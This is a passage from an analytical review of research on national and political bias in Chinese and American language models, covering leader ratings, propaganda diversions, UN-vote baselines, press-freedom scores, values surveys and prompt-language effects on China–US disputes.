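Chang and colleagues also put their questions to DeepSeek and OpenAI's model in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and in traditional Chinese, which is used mainly in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. If text from the mainland makes a model favour China, the effect should be larger in the simplified script. DeepSeek's ratings of Xi and China rose when the questions were in Chinese, and its favourable ratings of Xi stood out most in simplified Chinese. Its ratings of every country and leader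 differed significantly between English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, but its ratings of the United Nations did not differ significantly between English and simplified Chinese.

OpenAI's model responded to the change of language in much the same way, although it rated Xi much lower than DeepSeek's did. OpenAI and DeepSeek probably did not both train their models to view China differently in Chinese, so the shared shift is good evidence that training text affects the ratings. The gap over Xi is harder to explain by language, because it persists when both models answer the same question in the same script. It could come from post-training or from differences in the two models' training text.

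The researchers cut the larger samples down to the size of the smallest before comparing models, but with 1,200 answers each, even a difference too small to matter will be statistically significant. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. This moved the average ratings by up to 0.6 points, though the changes weren't statistically significant in the smaller samples used for that test. We could therefore conclude very little from a gap of 0.1 points between two models.

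When Chang and colleagues asked DeepSeek to justify its rating of Xi, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that the topic was highly sensitive and that it should acknowledge his role in China's development while avoiding domestic policy. Its answer then declared firm support for Xi's leadership in the style of a party newspaper, even though the same model placed China near the bottom of a list of countries.

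The audit also tested whether models that rate a leader favourably are more willing to believe flattering falsehoods. The researchers told DeepSeek and OpenAI's model how favourably to regard a leader, then asked whether the models agreed with false statements, such as that Putin had knelt before Xi. Higher assigned ratings led to more agreement. Because the researchers assigned the ratings, this shows that models can play a part consistently, not that DeepSeek's own opinion of Xi makes it more credulous. A more telling result is that DeepSeek rejected a false story that Xi was under house arrest, however low a rating the researchers had assigned. But it rejected a false story attacking Macron just as consistently, so this resistance was not limited to stories about China's leader.

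### When answers about other countries turn to China

For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), the Slovak think tank CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities, on subjects from cuisine to human rights. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5. They gave 5,920 answers in English, or 5,760 without those about Taiwan, which CEIAS analysed separately.

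When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi wrote one sentence about Australia and then turned to China's contribution to world peace under the Communist Party. CEIAS used Claude to score such departures from 0 to 3. An answer scored 2 if material about China displaced much of what it would have said about the country in question, and 3 if it barely discussed that country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric. Of the 5,760 answers, 551 (just under one in ten) scored 2 or 3. The departures were common in answers about political opposition, press freedom and Taiwan policy, but did not occur in answers about cuisine and geography.

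The rate was much higher in Mandarin for three of the four models. These are the shares of answers scoring 2 or 3 on the ten most sensitive topics:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

The test shows that certain topics prompt some Chinese models to promote the Chinese government, even when the user has asked about Estonia or Mongolia. It does not measure how models rank countries. An answer that harshly criticised the United States would score 0 as long as it did not use Beijing's framing, and it made little difference whether the country was China's friend or rival. The test also included no American model for comparison.

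The increase seen in Mandarin could come from Chinese training text, in which official phrases are common. It could also come from post-training, since developers preparing for a Chinese regulator's test have the most reason to train on questions in Chinese. The replies repeat a few slogans, such as "win-win cooperation", and often abandon the question, which looks more like a trained response than a general liking for China. Neither explanation easily accounts for Qwen, which also comes from a Chinese developer but whose answers hardly changed with the language.

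CEIAS asked each question only once per language and reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosting companies. Some hosts may add instructions or run altered versions of the models, which could explain part of the difference between Kimi and Qwen. Another weakness is that Claude scored the answers without a panel of human raters. This matters less for complete diversions, which made up 68% of the flagged answers and are easy to recognise.

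### Lives, countries and governments

DeepSeek's low rating of China is compatible with its praise for Xi, because the two answers need not come from a single preference. A person who would send medicine to Nigeria before Germany may still think that Germany has the better government. A choice between lives invites a judgement about need, which is consistent with GPT-4o and Claude putting the rich countries last. Questions about a government are more likely to draw a judgement about its conduct, on which newspapers, party officials and human rights groups have written a great deal.

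Chinese regulation gives developers strong reasons to control what a model writes about China's political system, but little reason to care whether the model would save a Chinese patient or a Nigerian one. Training for compliance could therefore change what a model writes about the Communist Party without changing whose lives it would choose to save.

The answer format probably affects the results too. A rating is a single digit, so it can't show whether a model repeats official positions when it writes prose. DeepSeek gave Taiwan one of its highest ratings in the 2025 audit, but in the CEIAS test a later version answered 90% of questions about Taiwan with official positions or similar evasions. Qwen, asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, first said that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. Someone who read only the written answers would have expected the models to rate China much higher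 than they did.

American models can show the same split. GPT-4o ranked American lives last, while the later GPT-5.3-chat leaned towards the American position on the Xinjiang sanctions. So even if a Chinese model placed a low value on Chinese lives, its developer could still have trained it to defend the Chinese government. A better test for home bias in how models value lives would be to check whether Chinese models value Chinese lives more highly, relative to Brazilian or Indian ones, than American models do. The country exchange rates for GPT-4o and Claude provide only the American data for that comparison.

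## Country judgements set against voting records, expert indices and public surveys

To call a model's ranking of countries biased, researchers first have to decide what an unbiased ranking would look like. The obvious standard for human lives is that all count equally, and GPT-4o departs from it when it treats ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. Judgements about governments have no such standard. Rating Norway's press as freer than North Korea's isn't bias against North Korea, because giving both the same score would be wrong.

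Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, distinguish between comparing a model's answers with an ideal, usually equal treatment, and comparing them with the world as it is. If a model predicts that people from developing countries have less schooling, and statistics confirm this, the model is accurate but still falls short of the ideal.

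Equal treatment is a good standard when nothing in a question distinguishes the countries. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models with requests that would shift power from one side to another, and compared the answers when the sides were swapped. Swapping two neutral countries made no difference beyond chance, but swapping the American and Chinese sides did. American and Chinese models were biased in the same direction.

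Researchers have compared models' answers about real countries with United Nations votes, expert scores and public surveys. Checking whether models treat countries equally is the wrong test for most such questions, because they also concern what the countries have done.

### Five tests built on Security Council records

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats on the fifteen-member UN Security Council and can veto its resolutions. Choi and colleagues assembled 722 records of draft resolutions, votes and meetings. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.3, a small Mistral model and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B on the five permanent members.

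In two of their tests, the researchers ask the model for opinions. In one, the model picks the more irresponsible or uncooperative of two countries in each of eight Council functions, such as settling disputes. In the other, it ranks all five countries by how much they contribute to a subject such as human rights, or by how badly they act on it. They compare both sets of answers with a baseline calculated from real votes.

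The other three tests need no such calculation. In one, models vote on 66 failed drafts as the representative of a given country, and the researchers compare these votes with the real ones. In another, models read resolutions that passed, are falsely told that one permanent member vetoed them, and name the member most likely to have done so. In the third, models write neutral headlines about the failed drafts, and the researchers measure whether the wording is closer to that of headlines portraying a country as supportive or as opposed.

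| Test | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 | Mistral | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject rankings: China below the baseline (of 7) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Subject rankings: United States above the baseline (of 7) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Worse of two countries: China below the baseline (of 8) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Simulated votes: China | −30.0 | +9.2 | +4.0 | +7.0 |
| Simulated votes: United States | +16.0 | +21.0 | +24.5 | +22.3 |
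| Imaginary veto: share blamed on China | 2% | 18% | 5% | 12% |
| Imaginary veto: share blamed on the United States | 60% | 11% | 3% | 32% |

In the subject rankings, the Chinese model Qwen3 placed China below the baseline in six of seven categories, and the other three models, which are American and French, did so in all seven. All four models placed the United States above the baseline.

The simulated votes look different. A positive score means that the model made a country more supportive of the drafts than it really was. Changing a real vote from against to in favour adds one point, and a smaller step adds half a point. Qwen3 scored +7 for China, but Llama, an American model, scored higher. Qwen3's score looks like home bias only when compared with GPT-4o-mini's −30, which is the exception.

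An earlier paper by the same group, *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2025), helps explain that exception. When GPT-4o-mini played China, it voted against about 46 of the 66 drafts, while China had actually opposed 12. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini predicted China's votes much better, scoring 56 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 28 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's votes therefore look more like an exaggeration of China's opposition, which reasoning partly corrects, than a stance OpenAI trained into its models.

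The scoring method also partly explains the high scores for the United States. A model that voted for every draft would score +30 for the United States but only +22.5 for China, because the United States actually voted against more of the drafts. Models do tend to vote yes. When Choi and colleagues repeated the test with ten elected Council members, such as Japan and Brazil, nearly all the scores were positive. Even allowing for this, Qwen3 scored about three quarters of the maximum for the United States and less than a third of the maximum for China.

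The headlines are the clearest case of Qwen3 treating China better than the other models do. Its average score for China was +0.006, compared with about −0.010 to −0.035 for the others. The differences are small, and Qwen3 scored the United States about the same as China, so this is at most favouritism relative to the other models.

### What the voting baseline rewards

Choi and colleagues chose voting records because experts disagree about how responsible each country is. Turning votes into a ranking takes judgement too, though. A vote in favour of a failed draft earns a country 0.5 points, an abstention earns nothing and a vote against costs 1 point. Applying these values to the vote totals in the group's 2025 paper gives a simple version of the baseline:

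| Country | In favour | Against | Abstained | Simple score | Vetoes since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 40 | 15 | 11 | +5.0 | 0 |
| China | 33 | 12 | 21 | +4.5 | 19 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 16 | 16 | +1.0 | 0 |
| United States | 33 | 27 | 6 | −10.5 | 27 |
| Russia | 32 | 32 | 2 | −16.0 | 42 |

China does well because it often abstains and votes against the fewest drafts. The last column, from *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), shows that this has little to do with vetoes. France voted against 15 of the drafts and the United Kingdom against 16, but neither vetoed any. A permanent member's vote against a draft is a veto only if the draft received the nine votes it needed to pass.

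The scoring also ignores the content of a draft resolution. If Russia proposed one defending its invasion of Ukraine, a French vote against it would lower France's score and a Chinese abstention would leave China's unchanged, though few people would consider the abstention more responsible.

The full baseline then adjusts for who wrote the drafts. If a country helped to write a share *s* of the drafts on a subject, its votes in favour count for 1 − *s* of their value and its votes against count for *s*. The reasoning is that supporting one's own draft is partly self-interested, and that opposition from an active author is a stronger signal. Take two invented countries that each cast ten votes in favour and ten against:

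score if *s* = 0.5: 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 − 10 × 1 × 0.5 = −2.5

score if *s* = 0.1: 10 × 0.5 × 0.9 − 10 × 1 × 0.1 = +3.5

A country that wrote little is barely penalized for its votes against. This probably helps China, which is second to France in the simple count but first in six of the seven subject categories in the full baseline. The United States is fourth or last in all seven.

These positions leave little room for any other result. A model cannot rank China above first, and it can hardly rank the United States below fourth or fifth. A model that ordered the five countries at random would, on average, place China below the baseline in about 5.2 of the seven categories and the United States above it in about 4.8. The observed counts of six and seven are higher, but much less striking against these averages.

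Comparisons between models are safer, because all four are measured against the same baseline. Qwen3 differs from the others by one category in the subject rankings and by none in the test of which country is worse, so neither test shows much sign of home bias. The tests could still miss some bias, because they count a model that ranks China second the same as one that ranks it last.

The standard used in the imaginary-veto test also has a problem. The researchers treat any blame as bias because no permanent member actually voted against these resolutions. But the model has to blame someone, and the sensible guess is a country that often uses its veto. Russia has cast 48% of the vetoes since 1990, the United States 31% and China 22%. Qwen3 blamed them at fairly similar rates of 54%, 32% and 12%.

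By this measure, all four models blame China too rarely, so a result that counted as bias against China now counts as leniency towards it. The leniency may not be real, because China has cast most of its recent vetoes together with Russia, and a model that can name only one country will tend to name Russia.

### Press freedom ratings against expert scores

With expert scores, researchers don't have to infer a country's character from its votes. Reporters Without Borders, which defends journalists, publishes the World Press Freedom Index, which relies on a questionnaire answered by journalists, researchers and other specialists. In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025) put the questionnaire's 117 questions to six models for each of 180 countries and converted the answers into scores out of 100.

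All six models were harsher than the experts. GPT-4's scores were 16.8 points lower on average and DeepSeek's 5.6 points lower. A model this harsh could favour its home country and still rate it below the experts, so the researchers separate general harshness from home bias:

score = country effect + α × home + β × model + γ × (home × model)

Here "model" is 1 for a score from the model and 0 for one from the experts, so β is the average difference between the model's scores and the experts'. "Home" is 1 for the country where the developer is based. The home bias, γ, is how many more points the model gives this country than β alone would predict. For GPT-4, β is −16.8 and γ is 8.1, so a typical country with an expert score of 70 would get about 53 from GPT-4, but the United States would get about 61 with the same expert score.

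The main text and an appendix give different estimates of home bias:

| Model | Home country | General harshness | Home bias, main text | Home bias, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | −5.58 | 11.49 | 26.51 |
| Gemini | United States | −16.75 | 9.53 | 6.51 |
| Qwen | China | −16.04 | 9.2 | – |
| GPT-4 | United States | −16.84 | 8.06 | 5.47 |
| Mistral | France | −11.85 | 2.29 | −2.91 |
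| Falcon | United Arab Emirates | −16.60 | 1.9 | 18.02 |

The comparison of home bias between Chinese and American models depends heavily on which estimates are used. In the main estimates, the two Chinese models favour China about as much as the two American models favour the United States, but in the appendix estimates, DeepSeek's home bias is four to five times as large as that of Gemini or GPT-4.

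The gap probably arises because all six models are harsher on countries with a free press than on countries without one. Loaiza and colleagues suggest that free journalists write a great deal about their own country's failings, while authoritarian governments suppress such reports, so the training text contains less criticism of authoritarian countries. If the appendix compares each model only with the experts, the shared leniency will look like home bias in DeepSeek and Falcon, and the shared harshness will hide home bias in the American and French models.

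The differences between the two columns are all in that direction, with the appendix figures higher for the models from China and the United Arab Emirates and lower for those from the United States and France. The main estimates seem to remove more of what the models have in common, so they are the better guide to home bias. They are still rough, because each depends on a model's scores for a single country.

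If the main estimates are about right, a home bias of this size can arise without a law like China's Article 4, since American models show it too. The small estimates for Mistral and Falcon fit the training-text explanation, because France and the United Arab Emirates supply much less of the web's text than the United States does. But these are only two models, and their developers may also have cared less about how their countries look.

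In the appendix, Qwen is lenient towards the United States and the United Arab Emirates as well as China, so some of its apparent bias towards China may reflect a tendency to rate countries leniently in general. DeepSeek showed no significant bias towards the United States. It rated press freedom in China nearly 20 points higher than experts did, although a DeepSeek model had put China near the bottom in the favourability ratings that Chang and colleagues collected.

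The press-freedom study uses one index, and repeating it with another would show whether the home bias extends beyond the press. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) has models repeat the judgements that country experts make for V-Dem, a database on democracy, across 54 indicators and 171 countries. It reports that the method worked very well. The press-freedom study's equation could be applied to those scores.

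### Whose values the models resemble

Models' answers can also be compared with those that ordinary people give in surveys. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has 36 statements about matters such as care, loyalty and purity, and the researchers had answers from 517 Chinese and 515 American people. The second used 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce or tax cheating are justifiable, with answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents.

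They first standardised the answers of each person and each model, so that a habit of giving high or low ratings would not affect the comparison. They then calculated how similar each model's answers (*x*) were to each person's (*y*):

similarity = Σ xᵢyᵢ / ( √Σ xᵢ² × √Σ yᵢ² )

A value of 1 means that the two rank the items in the same order, with the same relative gaps, 0 means that their answers are unrelated, and −1 means that they are opposite.

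All 20 models resembled Americans more than Chinese respondents on the moral questionnaire. Five models dropped out of the values survey because they refused to answer some questions, and the rest again resembled Americans more. On average, the models' similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese respondents by 0.30, and this gap was only 0.03 larger for American models than for Chinese ones. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese narrowed the gap slightly.

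Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, got a similar result with social psychologist Geert Hofstede's survey, which scores countries on six dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They added up the differences between a model's six scores and each country's. DeepSeek-V3 differed from the United States by 68.5 points and GPT-5 by 76.75. DeepSeek-V3 stayed closer to the United States than to China in both English and Chinese, with or without an instruction to answer as a Chinese or American person.

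OpenAI's models were less uniform. GPT-4's answers in English were 127.75 points from Chinese survey results and 191.75 from American ones. GPT-4.1's answers in Chinese were 89.25 points from the Chinese results, closer than those of either DeepSeek model.

Luther and Brown changed the survey questions to ask how the average person feels, because models often decline to describe their own feelings. But a model might then describe the society that appears most often in its training text. Luther and Brown also simulated only 20 respondents for each combination of model, language and assigned nationality.

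Other test formats show a larger difference between the two groups. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scores models on Hofstede's dimensions from their reactions to debate statements. Each model was tested in the main language of its developer's country. Qwen closely matched China's scores on every dimension. DeepSeek again differed from them, with low acceptance of unequal power and the highest indulgence of any model tested.

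*LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the fixed-scale and free-text answers of four Chinese and four American models. On the fixed scale, both groups of models differed from their own country's respondents on all nine cultural dimensions. A panel of other models scored the free-text answers from 1 to 7. On those scores, the Chinese models matched Chinese respondents on two dimensions, and the American models matched American respondents on one.

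One of the measures on which Chinese models matched Chinese people was pride in and loyalty to one's family or organisation, where the models scored 5.10 and the people 5.09. American models scored lower than Chinese models, at 4.51, but American people scored higher than Chinese people, at 5.77. The gap between Chinese and American models fits the stereotype of a collectivist China and an individualist America better than it fits the survey. A model can apparently match its home country by repeating a stereotype that happens to be right about that country.

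### Resembling a country and preferring it

These findings do not mean that Chinese models prefer the United States. In the study by Haslett and colleagues, the items that did most to bring the models closer to Americans concern care for others, homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and claiming benefits illegally. Someone in Shanghai could give typically American answers to all of them and still support Beijing's position on Taiwan.

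Even the questions about patriotism can't reveal a country preference. One statement in the moral questionnaire is that children should learn loyalty to their country. Because the country isn't named, a Chinese nationalist and an American nationalist would both strongly agree.

The resemblance may also come from training models to be harmless. Haslett and colleagues point out that harm is the reverse of care, the dimension on which American respondents scored much higher than Chinese ones. This training could therefore make a model's answers look American without changing its view of the United States. They also suggest English training text and distillation from American models as causes, but their data cannot separate the effects of the three.

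Votes in the UN General Assembly separate resemblance from preference more clearly. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models vote on 5,555 resolutions that the Assembly adopted between 1946 and 2025. He told them to judge only the content and not to represent any country. GPT-5 supported 97.3% of the resolutions, Gemini 2.5 Flash 88.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 77.8% and DeepSeek 37.8%.

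He then placed models and countries on a common scale that gives more weight to votes that divide the countries clearly. For 2001 to 2025, the three American models were closest to Russia among the five permanent Security Council members, and DeepSeek was closest to France. All four models were farthest from the United States. Voting similarly to a country does not show that a model prefers it.

The texts suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the models respond to a resolution's aims rather than to which countries support it. A resolution on the right to food passed by 187 votes to 2, with China and Russia in favour and the United States against, and all four models supported it. A model that favours a right to food will agree with Russia on this vote whether or not it favours Russia. The Assembly had adopted every resolution in the set, and the United States frequently votes against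 such resolutions, so a model that tends to approve of widely supported aims will often disagree with the United States.

Which country the models are closest to depends on the measure. Chupilkin also calculated a simple agreement score, which gives 1 for matching votes, 0 for opposite votes and 0.75 when one side abstains and the other votes yes or no. By this score the American models were closest to China rather than Russia, because both they and China vote yes very often.

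*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had models vote as delegates on 5,602 UN General Assembly votes from 1946 to 2012. GPT disagreed with China most, but Qwen and DeepSeek also tended to disagree with it, and DeepSeek agreed with China less than with any other permanent member of the Security Council. Yet DeepSeek is the model that rated press freedom in China nearly 20 points above the experts, so researchers have to ask a model about China itself to learn whether it favours the country.

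## Positions on disputes, by developer country and prompt language

A model that takes a position on a dispute between China and the United States usually sides with one of them, so questions about these disputes measure country preference more directly than questions about values do. Researchers can ask Chinese and American models the same question, using both English and Chinese with each model.

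If the same model answers differently when the prompt language changes, the shift may come from what it learned from text in that language, from post-training in that language or from an imperfect translation. If models from both countries favour China more when prompted in Chinese, the most likely cause is something they share, such as Chinese web text. A gap between Chinese and American models prompted in the same language needs another explanation.

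### Separating an opinion from a habit of agreeing

Guey and colleagues used this design for seven topics: Taiwan, the South China Sea, Xinjiang, tariffs, semiconductor restrictions, China's alternatives to the dollar, and the Belt and Road Initiative (China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad). Each topic has two opposed statements. One statement on Taiwan is that a formal American commitment to defend the island would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the other swaps "preserve" and "undermine". Five Chinese models, five American models and France's Mistral Small answered each statement 64 times in English and 64 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,712 answers.

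The options run from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2), with no neutral option. Let P be a model's average agreement with the pro-American versions and C its average agreement with the pro-Chinese ones:

position = (P − C) / 2

habit of agreeing = (P + C) / 2

A model that strongly agrees with both versions has P = C = 2. Its position is then 0 and its habit of agreeing is 2. A model that strongly agrees with the pro-American version and strongly disagrees with the other has a position of +2 and no habit of agreeing. The published results for each model are enough to work out P and C:

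| Model | Agreement with pro-American versions (P) | Agreement with pro-Chinese versions (C) | Habit of agreeing | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | +1.26 | +1.17 | +1.22 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | −1.26 | +0.19 | −0.54 | −0.73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.92 | +1.47 | +0.28 | −1.19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +1.41 | +0.36 | +0.89 | +0.52 |

Mistral agrees with nearly every statement, whether the wording is pro-Chinese or pro-American. Judged only on the pro-Chinese versions, it would seem almost as favourable to Beijing as DeepSeek, while the pro-American versions alone would suggest the opposite. Qwen disagrees with the pro-American versions and is nearly neutral on the pro-Chinese ones, so it still leans towards China when the statements are reversed.

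Mistral tends to agree with statements, while Qwen tends to disagree. Guey and colleagues describe the two models as equally acquiescent because a measure they call swing is 0.22 for both, but that figure can't be right for Mistral. For a single pair of statements, swing equals the size of the model's habit of agreeing, so Mistral's should average at least 1.22. The published figure seems to come from averaging over topics first, which lets topics whose first version is pro-American offset those whose first version is pro-Chinese. This error doesn't affect the models' positions.

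Reversing the statements doesn't make zero a neutral score, either. To count as pro-American on the dollar, a model has to agree that China's alternatives are more a destabilizing challenge to the world economy than legitimate diversification. A model could disagree with that without favoring China. Comparisons between models or languages are more reliable, because all the models responded to the same statements.

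### Developer country and language matter about equally

The Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the American models +0.12. GLM, the least pro-Chinese of the Chinese models at −0.35, still scored below every American model. After Guey and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, four of the five Chinese models leaned significantly towards China, and no American model leaned significantly either way.

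All 11 models moved towards China when asked in Mandarin, by 0.84 points on average. The researchers also asked the questions in Portuguese, to see whether any other language would have the same effect. The average shift in Portuguese was only 0.12 points, and three models didn't move towards China at all, so the effect is mostly specific to Mandarin.

Averaging the published results by group shows how the two factors combine:

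| | English | Mandarin | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Chinese models | −0.22 | −1.27 | −1.05 |
| Five American models | +0.47 | −0.23 | −0.69 |
| Gap between the groups | 0.69 | 1.04 | |

American models prompted in Mandarin take about the same position as Chinese models prompted in English. The American models' shift between languages supports the training-text explanation, as did the similar shift in OpenAI's ratings of Xi Jinping. The gap between American and Chinese models within each language could come from either post-training or training text.

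DeepSeek accounts for most of the Chinese models' lean toward China in English. It scored −0.90, while the other four averaged −0.05. Someone using those four only in English might notice little home bias overall, although Qwen and MiniMax still clearly took China's side on the dollar.

Topic, developer country and prompt language each explain about 9% of the variation in the answers. Two thirds is unexplained, mostly because models from the same country differ and because a model's answers vary when the question is repeated. OpenAI is the only developer with two models in the study, and their positions are half a point apart (+0.52 for GPT-4o-mini and +0.02 for GPT-5.3-chat). That is more than half the gap between the Chinese and American averages, so differences between individual models could account for a good part of it.

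### The gap is widest on sovereignty

The difference between the two groups depends heavily on the topic:

| Topic | American models | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to the dollar | −1.02 | −1.16 | 0.14 |
| Tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 | 0.38 |
| Semiconductors | +0.87 | +0.03 | 0.84 |
| Belt and Road | +0.23 | −0.72 | 0.95 |
| South China Sea | +0.14 | −0.94 | 1.08 |
| Xinjiang | +0.19 | −0.99 | 1.18 |
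| Taiwan | +0.82 | −0.68 | 1.50 |

The gap is largest on the three topics that concern China's sovereignty. If each model simply favoured its home country, the gap would also be large on the dollar and tariffs, where American interests are just as much at stake. The pattern fits post-training aimed at the subjects Chinese regulators care about most. It also fits the training-text explanation, because censorship leaves Chinese text especially one-sided on these subjects.

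The shift towards China in Mandarin isn't uniform either. xAI's Grok changed sides on Xinjiang (from +0.63 to −1.65) and Belt and Road (from +1.12 to −1.63). On Taiwan and the dollar, it kept its opinion but expressed it more strongly. Its Taiwan score became more pro-American, rising from +1.01 to +1.70, and Claude's moved the same way. Its dollar score went from −1.00 to −1.64. Some of the average shift towards China may therefore reflect more emphatic answers in Mandarin rather than a change of opinion.

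Translation is another possible cause. Each statement has only one Mandarin version, so asking it 64 times can't average out a flaw in the wording. For instance, the English statement on Xinjiang mentions "genuine" human rights concerns, and the Mandarin one leaves out "genuine". This omission should make the pro-American version slightly easier to accept in Mandarin, so it can't explain the shift towards China, but other translation differences could have the opposite effect.

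Prompt language also matters on questions unrelated to China. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that the language of a question changed how three models assessed the war in Ukraine. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, such as immigration and AI regulation. On each topic, the models wrote texts supporting a policy, opposing it and treating it neutrally, and the researchers measured where the neutral texts fell between the two sides.

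Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in that experiment, and the choice of model for 12%. But systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The rest came from differences between the ten requests on each topic, which varied in genre and phrasing. Every model received the same translations, so Amayuelas and colleagues can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of how the requests were worded in it.

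The Chinese script used in a prompt may also matter. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status in English and in traditional Chinese. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and avoided Beijing's phrases. DeepSeek's chat model passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, the reverse of the usual pattern. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, suspects that Chinese developers deliberately target English speakers. A simpler explanation is that a model learns Taiwan's own position from text in traditional characters. With only ten questions, the difference could also be due to chance.

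### Writing about China and the United States

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) tested how models help with writing, which is a more common use than asking a chatbot how strongly it agrees with a political statement. The study drew 60 issues from about 13,400 news articles, 30 about China from American outlets and 30 about the United States from Chinese outlets. Two American and two Chinese models were then asked to write texts on these issues, such as a letter, a novel plot or a report outline. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each text on a five-point scale from entirely favourable to entirely critical.

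Subtracting the share of critical texts from the share of favourable ones gives each model's balance in percentage points:

| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

In English, all four models wrote more critical than favourable texts on the China issues, and the Chinese models were only somewhat milder than the American ones. All four became more favourable in Chinese. GPT-4o-mini's balance rose by 36 points and DeepSeek's by 41.

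On the US issues, the American models became slightly more favourable when prompted in Chinese, while the Chinese models became more critical. This suggests that Chinese text doesn't affect all models in the same way. However, a favourable text on one of these issues isn't always favourable to the United States, because the issues include China's report on American human rights and Chinese cooperation with Russia against the United States.

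Lim and Röttger compared prompt language and developer country using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two groups of texts have the same mix of stances and rises as the mixes diverge. The average was slightly higher between languages (0.066) than between developer countries (0.056), but this order was reversed on the US issues. Averaging their results for individual issues, which they calculated on a slightly different basis, gives 0.109 for language and 0.083 for developer country on the China issues, compared with 0.044 for language and 0.058 for developer country on the US issues.

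Their abstract presents sovereignty and human rights as the areas where language matters most, but their own figures for two of the most sensitive issues point the other way:

| Issue | Difference between languages | Difference between developer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Uyghurs | 0.172 | 0.467 |
| Control over Tibet | 0.167 | 0.414 |
| Xi Jinping's approach to governance | 0.224 | 0.088 |
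| Response to COVID-19 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| Push for technological self-reliance | 0.211 | 0.010 |

Changing the prompt language affects American and Chinese models in much the same way on COVID-19 and technology, as one would expect if they were trained on similar Chinese text. The developer's country matters far more on the Uyghurs and Tibet. Chinese developers have strong reasons to control answers on these subjects, so the post-training explanation seems most plausible here.

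### How a small language gap can hide a strong lean

A model that favours China equally in both languages has no language gap, so the gap alone cannot reveal that preference. Two audits of commercial models illustrate this problem. They appear on the website of a 2026 study in *Nature* by Hannah Waight and colleagues, which traces the influence of state media on language models. The audits cover nine models, two from DeepSeek and seven American, and use 828 questions about the leaders, governments and institutions of six countries.

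*Model Audit* compares each model's Chinese answer with its own English answer. Machine translation puts both answers into the same language, and a panel of judge models then picks the one that reflects more positively on the subject. On questions about China, DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer won 59% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. This small margin is measured against English answers that already describe China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", the government's own term for it.

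*Cross-Model Audit* therefore also compares answers from different models in the same language. It treats each model in each language as a separate competitor, which makes 18, and gives each a score *s* according to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(answer i is more favourable than answer j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The difference between two models' scores is the log-odds that the judges will find one model's answer more favourable than the other's. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-Chinese model in both languages. Its score was about 3.7 above the average, which corresponds to odds of about 40 to 1, so the judges would find its answer more pro-Chinese than an average model's about 98% of the time.

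Looking only at the difference between languages can mislead about which model has the bigger problem. Suppose one model scores 3.5 in English and 3.9 in Chinese, and another scores −0.6 in English and +0.6 in Chinese. The first model's Chinese answers would beat its English answers 60% of the time, compared with 77% for the second model. But the first model's English answers would beat the second model's Chinese answers about 95% of the time.

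The same thing may have happened in Bladon and Bent's scenarios. Chinese prompts moved five of their seven assistants towards China, but Qwen, which already strongly favoured China in English, fell from +2.91 to +1.92.

The figure of 40 measures how reliably the judges prefer DeepSeek's answers, not how much more favourable those answers are, so answers that were consistently but only slightly more favourable would also score highly. DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer in the audit, so the result can't be extended to Qwen or GLM. It agrees with a finding by the American standards agency NIST that earlier DeepSeek models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American reference models.

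### Refusals and the choice of judge

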